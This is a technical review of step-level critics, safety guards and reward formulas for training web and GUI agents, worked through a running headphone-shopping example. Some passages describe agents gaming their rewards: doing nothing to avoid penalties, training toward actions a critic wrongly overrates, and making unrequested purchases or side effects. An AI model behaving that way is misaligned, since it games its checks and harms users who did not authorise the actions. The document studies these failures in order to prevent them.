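A zero has drawbacks as a training signal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the penalty is then the same for two violations as for one, so an agent that has already bought one pair gets no further penalty for buying a second. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains driving models, reports that a multiplied score loses its learning signal whenever the model violates any of the terms. The paper instead keeps the constraints separate and targets 99% compliance with each.

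*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* warns that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, even one that counts every violation. For a single choice, setting the penalty weight λ above 1 prevents this. A checklist score can't exceed 1, so an action that is certain to violate a constraint always scores below a harmless one. Over a whole trajectory, though, the rewards from many later steps could still add up to more than the penalty.

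*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines the reward as success minus λ times the number of violations. One of its training methods avoids choosing λ by using only successful runs with no violations. This is simple, but it discards every successful run in which a violation was wrongly flagged. The agents in that work call software tools and do not operate a GUI.

### The closest test of a step penalty

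*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) provides the best evidence for a separate penalty. It keeps the outcome reward and adds a program that checks every action against fixed rules. A violation lowers the reward for that action alone, and completing a required step, such as verifying a precondition, earns a small credit.

Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work in a command line, with a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting a database. Violations fell to 0.66 per attempt, from 3.71 with outcome-only training. The model took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with 4 for outcome-only training, so it wasn't avoiding violations just by doing less. It completed 9.7% of the tasks, compared with 12.2% for outcome-only training. Because both success rates are low and the difference is within the noise, it is hard to tell from this experiment whether the penalty makes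 an agent less useful. On easier tasks that Li and Shi built themselves, violations fell close to zero while success stayed high.

When they trained with the penalty but no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid penalties is to do nothing. They therefore advise penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress. The penalty worked reliably only when combined with the credit for compliant steps and a few example runs.

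Li and Shi argue that software can often detect a bad move with little computation but can't certify progress. In the headphone task, a program would check for new orders while a critic judged the search. This division of labor is sensible, but their rules were exact, whereas a GUI critic often has to infer a violation from a screenshot. A learned critic's false alarms could again give the agent an incentive to do nothing.

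A program can miss a violation if it checks for the wrong thing. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains tool-using agents for safety, includes items such as "must not call this tool", which a program compares with the list of tools the agent called. But a web agent can place an order by clicking "Buy now", by pressing Enter on a checkout page or through a saved one-click setting. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instructs its verifier that a missing event in the log proves only that this event didn't occur, not that the agent avoided the broader behavior. For orders, checking the shop's records would be more reliable than looking for one particular click.

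### What existing critics encode

Web-Shepherd's checklist has no separate item type for prohibitions. Other critics and test sets include constraints, but mostly for judging the whole attempt rather than each step.

Annotators for *CUARewardBench* marked a whole trajectory successful only if the final state matched the instruction and the agent had caused no harmful side effects, meaning unrequested changes that someone would have to correct. The step labels depend only on contribution to success, but they cover side effects indirectly because a step that causes one makes success less likely. However, both trajectory criteria concern the final state. If the agent buys the headphones and then cancels the order, the final state may look fine even though the agent broke the user's condition.

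Programs that check only for the requested result leave more unchecked. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its validators would accept a run that also created a duplicate record or changed something unrelated. An audit of tasks that only asked for information found unrequested changes in 9 of 465 runs by one agent and 2 of 466 by another. These rates are low, but the tasks were short and confined to one platform, and the paper predicts that side effects will matter more in harder settings.

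Shang and colleagues' adaptive-group critic comes closest to putting constraints into a step reward. It writes constraints for each group of actions, including what must remain unchanged. A "harmful" label on either the action or its group sets the step's reward to 0.

Without these written notes, the critic rejected 65.2% of incorrect steps, down from 73.9%. This suggests that the notes help, but they describe the target state and a sensible route as well as the constraints, so the test doesn't show the effect of the constraints alone. Writing a constraint down also doesn't guarantee that the critic will apply it. In 12 of the 63 disagreements with human labels that Shang and colleagues examined, the critic failed to enforce an explicit requirement, such as a time range or "on sale".

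The scale also has no scores below 0, so a click that does nothing and an unauthorized purchase both get 0. Training on these scores would discourage both equally, although the purchase is far worse.

Rosset and colleagues handle side effects differently because no list can anticipate every way a task can go wrong. After their verifier scores the planned criteria, it checks the attempt separately for unrequested actions with material consequences and deducts process points based on how serious each one is. This catches an unrequested warranty that no criterion prohibited, but only after the agent has bought it.

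### Benchmarks for compliance

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) contains 375 tasks with 3,057 policies attached. The tasks use GitLab, an online shop's administration site and SuiteCRM, a customer database. A policy might require the agent to ask before deleting a record, to stay out of financial reports, or not to invent missing data. Programs check the agent's actions, the pages it visits and the text it enters.

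The main measure is completion under policy. For each task,

completion under policy = C × 1[V = 0],

where C is 1 if the agent completed the task, V is the number of violations, and the bracketed term is 1 only if there were none. This is a veto on the whole trajectory.

Levy and colleagues tested three agents based on GPT-4o and gave them the policies with every observation. The agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed. The weakest agent had the smallest gap, completing 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without a violation. It seldom got far enough for the policies to apply, so it was not necessarily more careful.

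Completion under policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on those with the most, while plain completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways to handle several constraints at once. But the drop could also be explained by each added policy giving agents another chance to commit a violation. If plain completion was about 24% throughout, three quarters of completed tasks complied when there was one policy. If five policies each carried the same independent risk, 0.75⁵, or 24%, of completed tasks would comply with all five, compared with the roughly 29% implied by the 7.1% figure.

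Some violations may also result from how the checks work. For consent, a program compares the agent's question with a required message, so an agent that asks for consent in very different words could fail the check. Consent was one of the two areas that accounted for most of the violations.

These results predate current models, but researchers still use the benchmark. *SkillHarness* (2026), for example, applies its rule-based checks on GitLab and SuiteCRM. In both cases, the checks evaluate an agent's performance but do not reward each step.

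### Models that judge an action's risk

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites to train models that assess an action before the agent takes it. Trained annotators sorted them into three levels:

- Safe: no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- Low risk: minor and reversible, such as logging out or adding an item to a basket.
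- High risk: serious or irreversible, such as posting the review or deleting an account.

The user chooses the level at which the agent has to stop, and can then approve, reject or change the action. In the headphone task, a threshold of "low" would interrupt the click on "Add to basket" that the user asked for, while "high" would allow that click and should stop "Buy now".

GPT-4o, the best model tested without special training, chose the right risk level for 57.5% of actions. Training a 7B model on the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions it recognized from 20% to 76%. On social media and entertainment sites, which were not in the training data, the trained model recognized only 66.8% of high-risk actions. Even at 76%, if its errors were independent, it would catch every high-risk action in a task with three of them only 44% of the time.

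The model also labels steps as high risk too early. It flagged "Checkout", although the button didn't yet place an order, and intermediate steps in a passport application. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

The guard labels an action's risk, which doesn't establish whether the action breaks a user's constraint. Its input includes the page, the proposed action and the definitions of the three risk levels, but not the user's instruction. It should therefore give "Buy now" the same label whether the user asked for a purchase or forbade one. Its labels are suitable for deciding when to ask the user, but not for scoring whether a step was correct.

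More recent guards use more context. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) screens the instruction and then predicts what a phone agent's action will do. With one 8B agent, the paper's combined measure of safety and usefulness rose from 0.191 to 0.596, and its measure of risk fell from 0.347 to 0.135. These composite scores don't show how many harmless actions the guard blocked.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard on written policies for agents that call software tools. Every violation in its data uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so the guard can't rely on a list of banned tools. Compared with stating the policy in the agent's prompt, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless calls. This supports using a separate check rather than a prompt, but more than half of the attacks that succeed against the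 prompt would still succeed against the guard.

All three projects use their models to decide whether to allow an action. None reports using them as a step reward for a GUI agent.

### Conditions that nobody stated

Users leave out many conditions because they seem obvious. Someone who asks an agent to add headphones to the basket doesn't add "and don't delete what is already there". A language model can infer some of these conditions. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, treats a result as unintended if the user didn't request it, a careful agent could have avoided it, and it violates a normal expectation. Deleting the basket's other contents would meet all three criteria.

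*SCOUT* (2026), a safety judge for computer-use agents, has a similar rule. It judges safety separately from task completion and labels an attempt unsafe only if it caused damage that a reasonable user wouldn't have expected, so harmless detours don't count. A developer could also reuse a standard list of side effects across tasks, such as the one in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which includes deleting files, changing network settings and sending messages to unintended recipients.

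Other conditions depend on facts that the critic finds only during the task. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on hazards that they can notice only by combining two harmless facts, in areas such as allergies and medication. An agent might have to connect a lunch order with a note elsewhere about a guest's nut allergy. A checklist based on the instruction alone can't include this condition, so the critic would have to add it when it sees the note.

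Organizational rules need a standing policy because they can't be inferred from the instruction. *ST-WebAgentBench* ranks these rules above the user's preferences, and the user's preferences above the task. One policy requires new code repositories to stay private even if the user asks for a public one.

The agent may need to ask the user about personal preferences. If the headphones cost $96 plus $8 for delivery, only the user knows whether they count as "under $100". Rosset and colleagues assume that a user who asks for a restaurant booking through one website would usually accept another, unless the instruction suggests otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a booking site, but a wrong guess about a budget costs the user money.

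A critic that tries to infer unstated conditions may also invent some. Rosset and colleagues found that language models frequently added "phantom criteria" that the task never mentioned, which lowered the scores of agents that had done what the user asked. One invented item can lower a six-item average by at most a sixth of the full score, but it can reduce the score to zero if it acts as a veto. If the critic invented a four-star minimum for the headphones and used it as a veto, it would reject every correct action involving a suitable pair with a lower rating.

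Shang and colleagues limit this risk by telling their critic to derive requirements only from the instruction and explicit task rules. But this also excludes the nut allergy and the basket's other contents. A compromise would be to let the critic veto only on conditions it can trace to the instruction or a written policy, and to turn inferred conditions into questions for the user. The agent would then ask about the allergy before placing the order, and a phantom criterion would delay the user by only a few seconds.

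## Do step critics help an agent choose better actions at run time?

A step critic can help at run time if it judges the agent's proposed actions better than the agent does. In the best-documented test, a trained critic raised the success rate on WebArena-Lite by 8 to 11 percentage points, while a general-purpose model in the same role barely raised it or lowered it. The results are from 2025 and the agents tested are from 2024.

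### Choosing among several proposals

The simplest procedure is reward-guided search. When Kim and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd this way, each step went as follows:

1. The agent generates 20 responses to the current screen, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. The five most frequent actions become the candidates.
3. The critic scores each candidate against its checklist before any of them runs.
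4. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score. If there is a tie, it executes the one it proposed more often.

The agent executes only one action per step on the website, so it can compare eight drafts of an email and send one. If it compared eight completed attempts, the recipient would get eight emails.

The table shows the results on the 165 tasks, with the number of completed tasks in brackets.

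| Critic | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% (39) | 31.52% (52) |
| GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75% (26) | – |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a checklist | 24.24% (40) | 26.67% (44) |
| Web-Shepherd 3B | 32.12% (53) | 36.97% (61) |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 34.55% (57) | 39.39% (65) |

All the critics chose among candidates generated in the same way, so the differences between them come from their judgments, not the extra sampling. GPT-4o-mini with the 8B critic completed more tasks than GPT-4o alone.

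The gain for GPT-4o is less certain than the gain for GPT-4o-mini. If the runs were independent samples, the 18 extra tasks for GPT-4o-mini would be about 2.2 standard errors, and the 13 extra tasks for GPT-4o about 1.5. GPT-4o's gain also varied by site. With the 8B critic, it went from 6 to 10 completed tasks on the forum and from 6 to 11 on the map site, but fell from 18 to 15 on GitLab, where it had been strongest.

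Much of the benefit depended on the critic's training data. Kim and colleagues normally trained with four rejected actions for every preferred one. With a critic trained on equal numbers of each, GPT-4o-mini completed 24.85% of the tasks, only two tasks more than it completed alone. A critic apparently needs training on many kinds of mistakes to detect the ones an agent proposes.

Zhang and colleagues used WebArbiter, which compares candidates in pairs, for the same kind of search. The April 2026 version of their paper reports a gain of up to 6.4 points over Web-Shepherd on WebArena-Lite, while the ICLR 2026 abstract reports up to 7.2 points over the best earlier critic. Either gain amounts to 11 or 12 tasks in the most favorable case.

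WebArbiter led by 25 points in ranking actions on the WebArena steps of WebPRMBench, but by about 7 points in completed tasks. One likely reason is that an agent that chooses a better action at one step can still fail at a later step for another reason. Another is that the benchmark always includes a right action among its five candidates, while an agent's candidates may all be wrong.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* also uses page predictions to guide search. During training, the model describes the result of an action. A judge then compares the description with two real pages, one produced by that action and the other by a different action from the same starting page. The model receives a reward if the judge matches the description to the right page.

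This teaches the model to describe how the actions differ. For the headphone task, a useful description would mention that a panel with return costs opens, and leave out the menus that stay the same. The paper reports that choosing actions with these descriptions raised success on WebArena-Lite. But the model's training examples came from WebArena's own sites, so this is weak evidence that the method would help on unfamiliar websites.

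### Tree search with backtracking

In tree search, the agent keeps a list of the candidate actions it doesn't execute, whereas in reward-guided search it discards them. If a later page turns out badly, the agent can return to an earlier page and try another action from the list. In the headphone task, it could open the $79 pair, find that returns cost money, and go back to open the second result.

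*WebOperator* (December 2025) uses GPT-4o to propose up to three actions per step and to score them with a checklist like Web-Shepherd's. Several earlier tree searches executed each action and scored the page it led to, which is safe only if the agent can undo every action. *WebOperator* scores actions before executing them one at a time.

Returning to an earlier page is difficult because websites change. *WebOperator* opens a second browser tab, goes to the nearest page it can reach by URL, and repeats the remaining clicks from there. It checks the page against a stored copy along the way. If something important differs, it closes the tab and picks another action, leaving the original page untouched. About 40% of the successful WebArena tasks involved at least one such return.

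Irreversible actions get separate treatment:

- Before execution, *WebOperator* flags clicks on most buttons, and presses of the Enter key, as potentially destructive. Buttons with labels such as "search" or "back" are exempt. The agent generally tries safe actions first.
- After execution, it inspects the browser's network requests. A request that only retrieves data counts as harmless, while one that submits, changes or deletes data counts as destructive.
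- After a destructive action, it discards the waiting list and starts a new tree from the current page, because the earlier pages may no longer be valid.

Only about 37% of the flagged actions were destructive. That precision is acceptable for a rule that only postpones actions, but a postponed purchase can still go through. The rule would flag both "Add to basket" and "Buy now". When the waiting list is too long, *WebOperator* keeps only the highest-scoring destructive action, so if the critic overrates "Buy now", the purchase stays on the list.

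*WebOperator* completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with a budget of 20 steps per task, compared with 24.4% with a budget of 5. These results don't show how much the critic contributes. The paper tests its components by adding them one after another on a 155-task version of WebArena-Lite, but it doesn't test the system with only the critic removed.

| Version (each includes the components above it) | Tasks completed | Actions generated per task |
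|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 47.74% | 9.30 |
| Restrict and check the proposals | 53.55% | 8.67 |
| Several proposals per step | 52.90% | 24.06 |
| Merge duplicates and vary the prompts | 54.84% | 25.30 |
| Basic tree search | 51.61% | 24.79 |
| Handle destructive actions and use saved addresses | 51.61% | 27.09 |
| Rules for choosing from the waiting list | 58.71% | 29.67 |
| Check pages while backtracking | 60.00% | 31.34 |

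The change from one proposal to several comes closest to testing the critic, since something has to choose among them, and with it the agent completed one fewer task. Restricting the agent to valid actions added nine completed tasks without any scoring. Basic tree search reduced the total by five, and the rules for when to choose safe, destructive or final actions raised it by eleven. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from the critic's raw ranking, which fits the weak results that Kim and colleagues got from a prompted critic.

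In the first row, GPT-4o completed 47.74% of tasks without search, compared with 31.52% in Kim and colleagues' Web-Shepherd experiments. The two task sets differ slightly, but the 16-point gap is twice the gain from adding the 8B critic to GPT-4o. A better set-up may give a basic agent some of the same improvement as a critic, and more easily.

### Critique followed by revision

A critic can also return written comments, which the agent uses to revise its proposed action. Kim and colleagues had the agent revise an action when it scored lower than the previous step. The agent received Web-Shepherd's feedback and checklist labels, but not the score. It could revise up to twice, and then executed the highest-scoring version.

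GPT-4o-mini completed 23.64% of tasks on its own, 26.67% with comments from the 3B critic, and 27.88% with comments from the 8B critic. These gains amount to five and seven extra tasks, compared with 14 and 18 from search. Revision can produce an action that was not among those the agent first proposed, but here the agent revised only when the score fell and considered at most three versions.

That trigger can also fire on a correct step. In the headphone run, going back from the $79 pair is correct, but it may lower the score because the agent leaves the page where it seemed to be making progress on free returns. The rule would then prompt the agent to reconsider.

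GUI-Critic-R1 (2025) diagnoses errors in a proposed action before the agent executes it. GUI-PRA (2025) updates its memory of the task so that important details don't get lost in a long history, and uses tools to check how the screen has changed. Qian re-implemented both and compared them with VisCritic, which judges the screenshots before and after an action. Qian used the same fixed retry and recovery procedure for low-scoring steps with all three critics. The table shows task success for an agent based on Qwen2.5-VL.

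| Critic | AndroidWorld (34 tasks) | OSWorld (369) | WebArena (812) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 14.2% | 22.8% |
| GUI-PRA | 27.0% | 16.3% | 24.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 28.2% | 17.4% | 26.5% |
| VisCritic | 29.8% | 17.1% | 29.4% |

All three critics helped on all three benchmarks, and GUI-Critic-R1 did better than GUI-PRA on each. The WebArena gains are the most informative, since GUI-Critic-R1's 3.7 points there amount to about 30 tasks, while its gain on AndroidWorld is little more than one task. The figures come from the developer of a competing critic and may differ from those in the original papers. The comparison also lacks an agent that retries without a critic, so part of the gain may come from retrying.

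In another test by Qian, VisCritic raised the ShowUI agent's success rate on AndroidWorld from 19.8% to 24.8%. Without the check after each action, the rate was 21.4%. This suggests that seeing the real result helps more than predicting it, although the difference is again about one task.

### When search fails

A simple model shows when search pays off. Suppose each screen has one right action. Let p be the probability that the agent would choose it without help, q the probability that the candidates include it, and a the probability that the critic then picks it. Search improves the agent's choice if

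q × a > p.

If an agent chooses the right action 70% of the time and its candidates include the right action 90% of the time, a critic must pick correctly in more than 78% of those cases to improve on the agent. For a better agent, where those figures are 90% and 95%, the critic must pick correctly in almost 95%. A critic that helps a weak agent can therefore make a strong one worse by overruling its correct choices. GPT-4o-mini had this effect on GPT-4o, which completed eight fewer tasks with it as a critic, while GPT-4o-mini's own success rate barely changed.

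Kim and colleagues, *WebOperator* and Qian all used agents from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show that the same critics would help a frontier agent from 2026. Such agents still have room to improve, since GPT-5.5 failed most of WebArena-Lite's tasks in the audit described earlier. But to help, an 8B critic would have to recognize mistakes that a much stronger model missed.

Search also fails when all the candidates are alike. If the agent never proposes opening the returns panel, no critic can choose it. Sampling with more randomness can change the wording but not the actions, so *WebOperator* varies the prompt, for example by changing how much of the history it includes.

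*WebOperator* also merges equivalent candidate actions and adds up their scores. In an example from the paper, two equivalent actions score 0.4 each and a different one scores 0.5, so the merged action wins with 0.8. Merging works partly as a vote, which makes a single overrated action less likely to win, but two copies of a mediocre action can also beat a better one that the agent proposed only once.

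Adding candidate actions makes it more likely that one of them is right, but also that the critic overrates a wrong one. Suppose the critic has a 5% chance of scoring any given wrong action above the right one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one wrong action outscores the right one is then 19% with four wrong candidates and 62% with 19. Real errors are correlated, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a larger search still needs a more accurate critic.

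### The cost per step

An agent without search usually generates one response per step. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the agent generated 20 per step, and the critic generated five for each of up to five candidates. For the eight-step headphone run, that is 160 responses from the agent and up to 200 from the critic.

If a test case is one step with five candidates, the earlier estimates imply that the critic costs about half a cent per step with Web-Shepherd 3B and 44 cents with GPT-4o. The critic would then cost about 4 cents for the headphone run with Web-Shepherd 3B, or $3.50 with GPT-4o, on top of the cost of the agent's own responses. If each candidate counts as a test case, the critic costs five times as much.

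The claim that Web-Shepherd is ten times cheaper than GPT-4o-mini seems overstated. Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini costs $43.57 per 1,000 test cases, with an average of 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens per case. At OpenAI's launch prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, those cases would cost about $13, which would make Web-Shepherd about three times cheaper.

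Tree search can cost far more. Kim and colleagues estimate that running it on all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o alone would cost about $14,000, or $17 per task. The full version of *WebOperator* generated 31.34 actions per task, 3.6 times as many as the version with one checked proposal per step, and completed ten more of the 155 tasks.

Critics that write out their reasoning also delay every action. Search makes every task slower and more expensive for users, while using a critic for training adds time and expense for the developer, mainly during training.

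### Why success in search doesn't establish success in training

Reward-guided search only needs the right order among the candidates on one screen. If r(s, a) is the critic's score for action a on screen s, adding any amount b(s) that depends only on the screen leaves the choice unchanged:

the best a under r(s, a) + b(s) = the best a under r(s, a).

Suppose a critic adds 0.2 to the score of every action on a product page. In search, this doesn't change how the candidates on that page rank, because they all get the same bonus. But a training method that compares raw scores from different steps would reward the agent for staying on product pages. Such a method therefore needs scores that are comparable across steps, and also across tasks if it pools scores from different tasks.

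Tree search falls in between, because its waiting list contains actions from different pages. A checklist score such as Web-Shepherd's includes credit for work already done, so it may favor continuing from a late page over going back to an earlier one. *WebOperator* doesn't report how often this happened.

The critic's errors also affect the agent differently in search than in training. During search, the agent's parameters stay fixed, so the critic can only choose among actions the agent already proposes. Training changes those parameters so that the agent earns higher scores from the critic. If the critic overrates an action that the agent rarely takes, the error will seldom affect search, but training can make the action common.

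Kim and colleagues looked for early signs of this problem. For each search run, they subtracted the average score of the earlier steps from the score of the final step. With Web-Shepherd 3B, runs with a larger difference succeeded more often, while with GPT-4o-mini the difference had no clear relationship with success. They conclude that Web-Shepherd is less prone to rewarding failure. But no agent in these runs had trained against the critic, so the test can't show whether the relationship would hold after training. They left reinforcement learning with Web-Shepherd to future work because of the computing it needs.

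A critic that works well in training may not help an agent search for actions at run time. Critics that judge finished trajectories rely on evidence from later steps, so they can't rank actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Scattered errors can also average out in training, but at run time a single wrong ranking can lead the agent to click "Buy now" by mistake.

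## How are step scores turned into a reinforcement-learning signal?

Training methods convert step scores into advantages, which determine how much an update raises or lowers the probability of each action. Depending on the conversion formula, a favorable critic score for a click can make that click more likely, make it less likely or have no effect. If developers add up the step scores, a long failed attempt can receive a higher total than a short successful one.

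### GRPO with an outcome reward alone

When GRPO compares a group of attempts at the same task, an attempt i with the outcome reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The table applies this to four attempts at the headphone task.

| Attempt | What the agent does | Actions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
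| Detour run | Rules out the $79 pair, then adds the $89 pair | 8 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Purchase run | Does the same, but clicks "Buy now" at step 8 | 8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Unchecked run | Searches, filters, opens the $79 pair and adds it | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Speakers run | Searches for speakers, then scrolls nine times | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |

These two values match those in the earlier example with eight proposed actions, because a quarter of the rewards are again 1. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including the actions in the detour.

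The update makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO limits each change by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Once an action with a positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was when the agent collected the attempts, raising its probability further does not improve the objective.

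If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the outcome. Groups of eight attempts are common, and an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight 43% of the time. In those groups, only step scores can provide a signal.

### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

The simplest design adds the two rewards together. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, an open-source system for training and running GUI agents, define the reward as

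R = R_outcome + R_step.

After each action, a judge model assesses whether the action contributed to the task, based on the earlier actions and the screens before and after this one. The paper doesn't specify how large the step scores are compared with the outcome reward, or whether they are summed over an attempt.

Tang and colleagues combine this reward with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps. GiGPO finds steps at which different attempts reached the same state, then compares the discounted rewards that followed. In the headphone group, the detour run and the purchase run are both on the $89 pair's page after step 7. The detour run then adds the pair and ends with a reward of 1, while the purchase run clicks "Buy now" and ends with 0. Adding the pair therefore gets a step-level advantage of +1, and "Buy now" gets −1. GiGPO can make this comparison without a step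 critic.

Discounting also lets GiGPO favor shorter routes. Suppose another attempt opens the $89 pair directly from the filtered list and finishes in three actions, while the detour run needs six. With a discount of 0.95 per step, opening the $89 pair has a return of 0.90 and opening the $79 pair has a return of 0.77. But GiGPO can compare these choices only if more than one attempt reaches the same state, and changing content on a live website can make equivalent pages look different.

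### Adding the average step score

Wan and colleagues add the average of the step scores to the attempt's reward. For an attempt with Nᵢ steps, SeekJudge's reward is

Rᵢ = Sᵢ + (2 / Nᵢ) × Σ sᵢₖ,

where Sᵢ is the score for the whole trajectory and sᵢₖ is the score for step k. GRPO then standardizes Rᵢ within the group and gives every step of the attempt the same advantage.

Completing a subgoal scores 0.15, a difficult correct choice 0.10 and a correction 0.05. An ordinary step on the right path scores 0, an off-path step -0.05 and a wrong action -0.15. The average step score can therefore change an attempt's reward by at most 0.3 in either direction.

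In the detour run, opening the $79 pair and opening its returns panel score −0.05 each, going back scores 0.05, and adding the right pair scores 0.15. The step scores total 0.10 and average 0.0125, and they add 0.025 to the attempt's reward. If the trajectory score is 1 for the success and 0 for the failures, which is cruder than SeekJudge's own score, the four attempts' rewards are 1.025, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.12.

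The advantages become +1.73, −0.49, −0.60 and −0.64. The purchase run now ranks slightly above the speakers run, though both failed, but "Buy now" still gets the same advantage as the search before it. The step scores help rank whole attempts but don't assign credit to individual steps within them. Wan and colleagues also tried adding each step's own score to its reward, but this brought no consistent gain.

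### Standardizing step scores separately

Hao and colleagues instead calculate one advantage from the outcomes and another from the step scores, then add them. For step t of attempt i, the formula is

Aᵢₜ = (Rᵢ − μ_R) / σ_R + α × (rᵢₜ − μ_r) / σ_r.

Here μ_r and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of all step scores across the group's attempts. StainFlow sets the weight α to 0.5. Shang and colleagues use the same formula for their adaptive-group scores.

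This example uses the step scores invented earlier for the detour run (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1) and for the purchase run, which differs only in its final 0. It also assumes scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 for the unchecked run and 0 for all ten steps of the speakers run. The 30 scores have a mean of 0.483 and a standard deviation of 0.438. With α at 0.5, a score of 1 adds 0.59 to a step's advantage, a score of 0.5 adds 0.02, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.55.

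| Action | Outcome only | Average step score added | Separate step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour run: search | +1.73 | +1.73 | +2.32 |
| Detour run: open the $79 pair | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.75 |
| Purchase run: search | −0.58 | −0.49 | +0.01 |
| Purchase run: "Buy now" | −0.58 | −0.49 | −1.13 |
| Unchecked run: add the $79 pair | −0.58 | −0.60 | −1.13 |
| Speakers run: scroll | −0.58 | −0.64 | −1.13 |

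In the purchase run, the separate step advantage removes almost all of the blame from the search and nearly doubles the blame for "Buy now", which is what people usually want from a process reward.

It does much less about wasted steps in a successful run. Opening the $79 pair still gets +1.75, so training reinforces that step, though less than the better ones. Even with a score of 0, it would get +1.18. Turning that into a penalty would require an α above about 1.6, and the critic's score would then outweigh the outcome in many other steps.

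### ADMIRE: different rewards for successes and failures

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents ADMIRE, a method that rewards successful and failed attempts differently. When an attempt succeeds, it rewards only the milestones, so that the agent doesn't learn the unnecessary steps around them. When an attempt fails, it gives partial credit for the milestones the agent reached.

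The milestones come from the agent's own successes. When an attempt first succeeds at a task, GPT-4o reads its actions and screenshots and lists the essential steps, with placeholders for specific details. From the detour run, it might produce:

1. Search for <Product>.
2. Set the price filter to <Value>.
3. Check the returns policy.
4. Add <Product> to the basket.

After a later success, GPT-4o compares the new route with the list and changes the list only if the new route is clearly shorter or more precise. If the agent learns to tick a "free returns" filter, that step could replace the third milestone. In a note-deleting task described by Zheng and colleagues, the agent's route moved away from a fixed list during training, and it rarely hit the later milestones. With an updated list, it kept hitting all four.

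#### Matching actions to milestones

ADMIRE compares a text description of each action with the next unfinished milestone. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns both texts into lists of numbers, and the action counts as a hit if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.75. ADMIRE moves to the next milestone only after a hit. In the unchecked run, adding the $79 pair doesn't count as a hit because the next unfinished milestone is still the returns check.

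On 500 hand-labeled pairs of milestones and actions, this matching was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for GPT-4o. It took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o took about 780. Zheng and colleagues argue that the fixed order makes matching more reliable in practice. The order prevents early matches with later milestones, but not false matches with the current one. If each irrelevant action had a 19% chance of a false match, three of them would have a 47% chance of advancing the list at least once.

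Text matching can also credit an action that went wrong on the screen, because it compares only the texts. A prompt in the same paper gives an example where the description mentions the "Add" button but the click landed on "delete".

#### Calculating the reward

In a successful attempt, a step that hits a milestone earns its similarity score, and every other step earns 0. In a failed attempt, every step earns

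k / K + 0.5 × similarity,

where K is the number of milestones, k is the number reached, and the second term applies only to hits. The paper's text defines k as the total for the attempt, while its pseudocode uses the count so far. The calculations here follow the pseudocode.

ADMIRE multiplies this milestone reward by a weight λ and adds it to the outcome reward, which is 1 for every step of a success. It also subtracts 0.5 for an action in an invalid format. The weight is

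λ = 0.3 × 0.99^epoch,

so it falls to about 0.11 after 100 epochs and 0.04 after 200, and the outcome gradually dominates. Keeping λ constant did not hurt the agent in their tests. Finally, ADMIRE standardizes the combined rewards over all steps of all attempts in the group.

The table shows the purchase run at the start of training, with λ = 0.3 and an assumed similarity of 0.9 for every hit. The advantages come from the same four attempts as before.

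| Purchase run | Milestones so far | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 1 (hit) | 0.21 | −0.48 |
| 2. Set the price filter | 2 (hit) | 0.29 | −0.31 |
| 3. Open the $79 pair | 2 | 0.15 | −0.62 |
| 4. Open its returns panel | 3 (hit) | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| 5–7. Go back, open the $89 pair and its returns panel | 3 | 0.23 | −0.45 |
| 8. Click "Buy now" | 3 | 0.23 | −0.45 |

Opening the returns panel of the wrong pair completes the third milestone, so opening the panel of the right pair at step 7 earns no bonus. This also happens in the detour run, where step 4 gets an advantage of +1.92 and the more useful step 7 gets +1.31. A milestone that specified a pair with free returns might help, but the match would still depend on the action's description rather than what the panel showed.

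"Buy now" also gets slightly more reward than the search at step 1. The partial credit can rise but never fall, so a serious mistake brings no direct penalty and late steps are favored over early ones. ADMIRE gives credit for how far the attempt has come, not for whether each action helped.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose the detour run had also ended with "Buy now". The group then has two purchase runs, one unchecked run and one speakers run, and all four have an outcome of 0. The table shows what the agent would learn from each design, assuming for ADMIRE that an earlier success has supplied the milestones.

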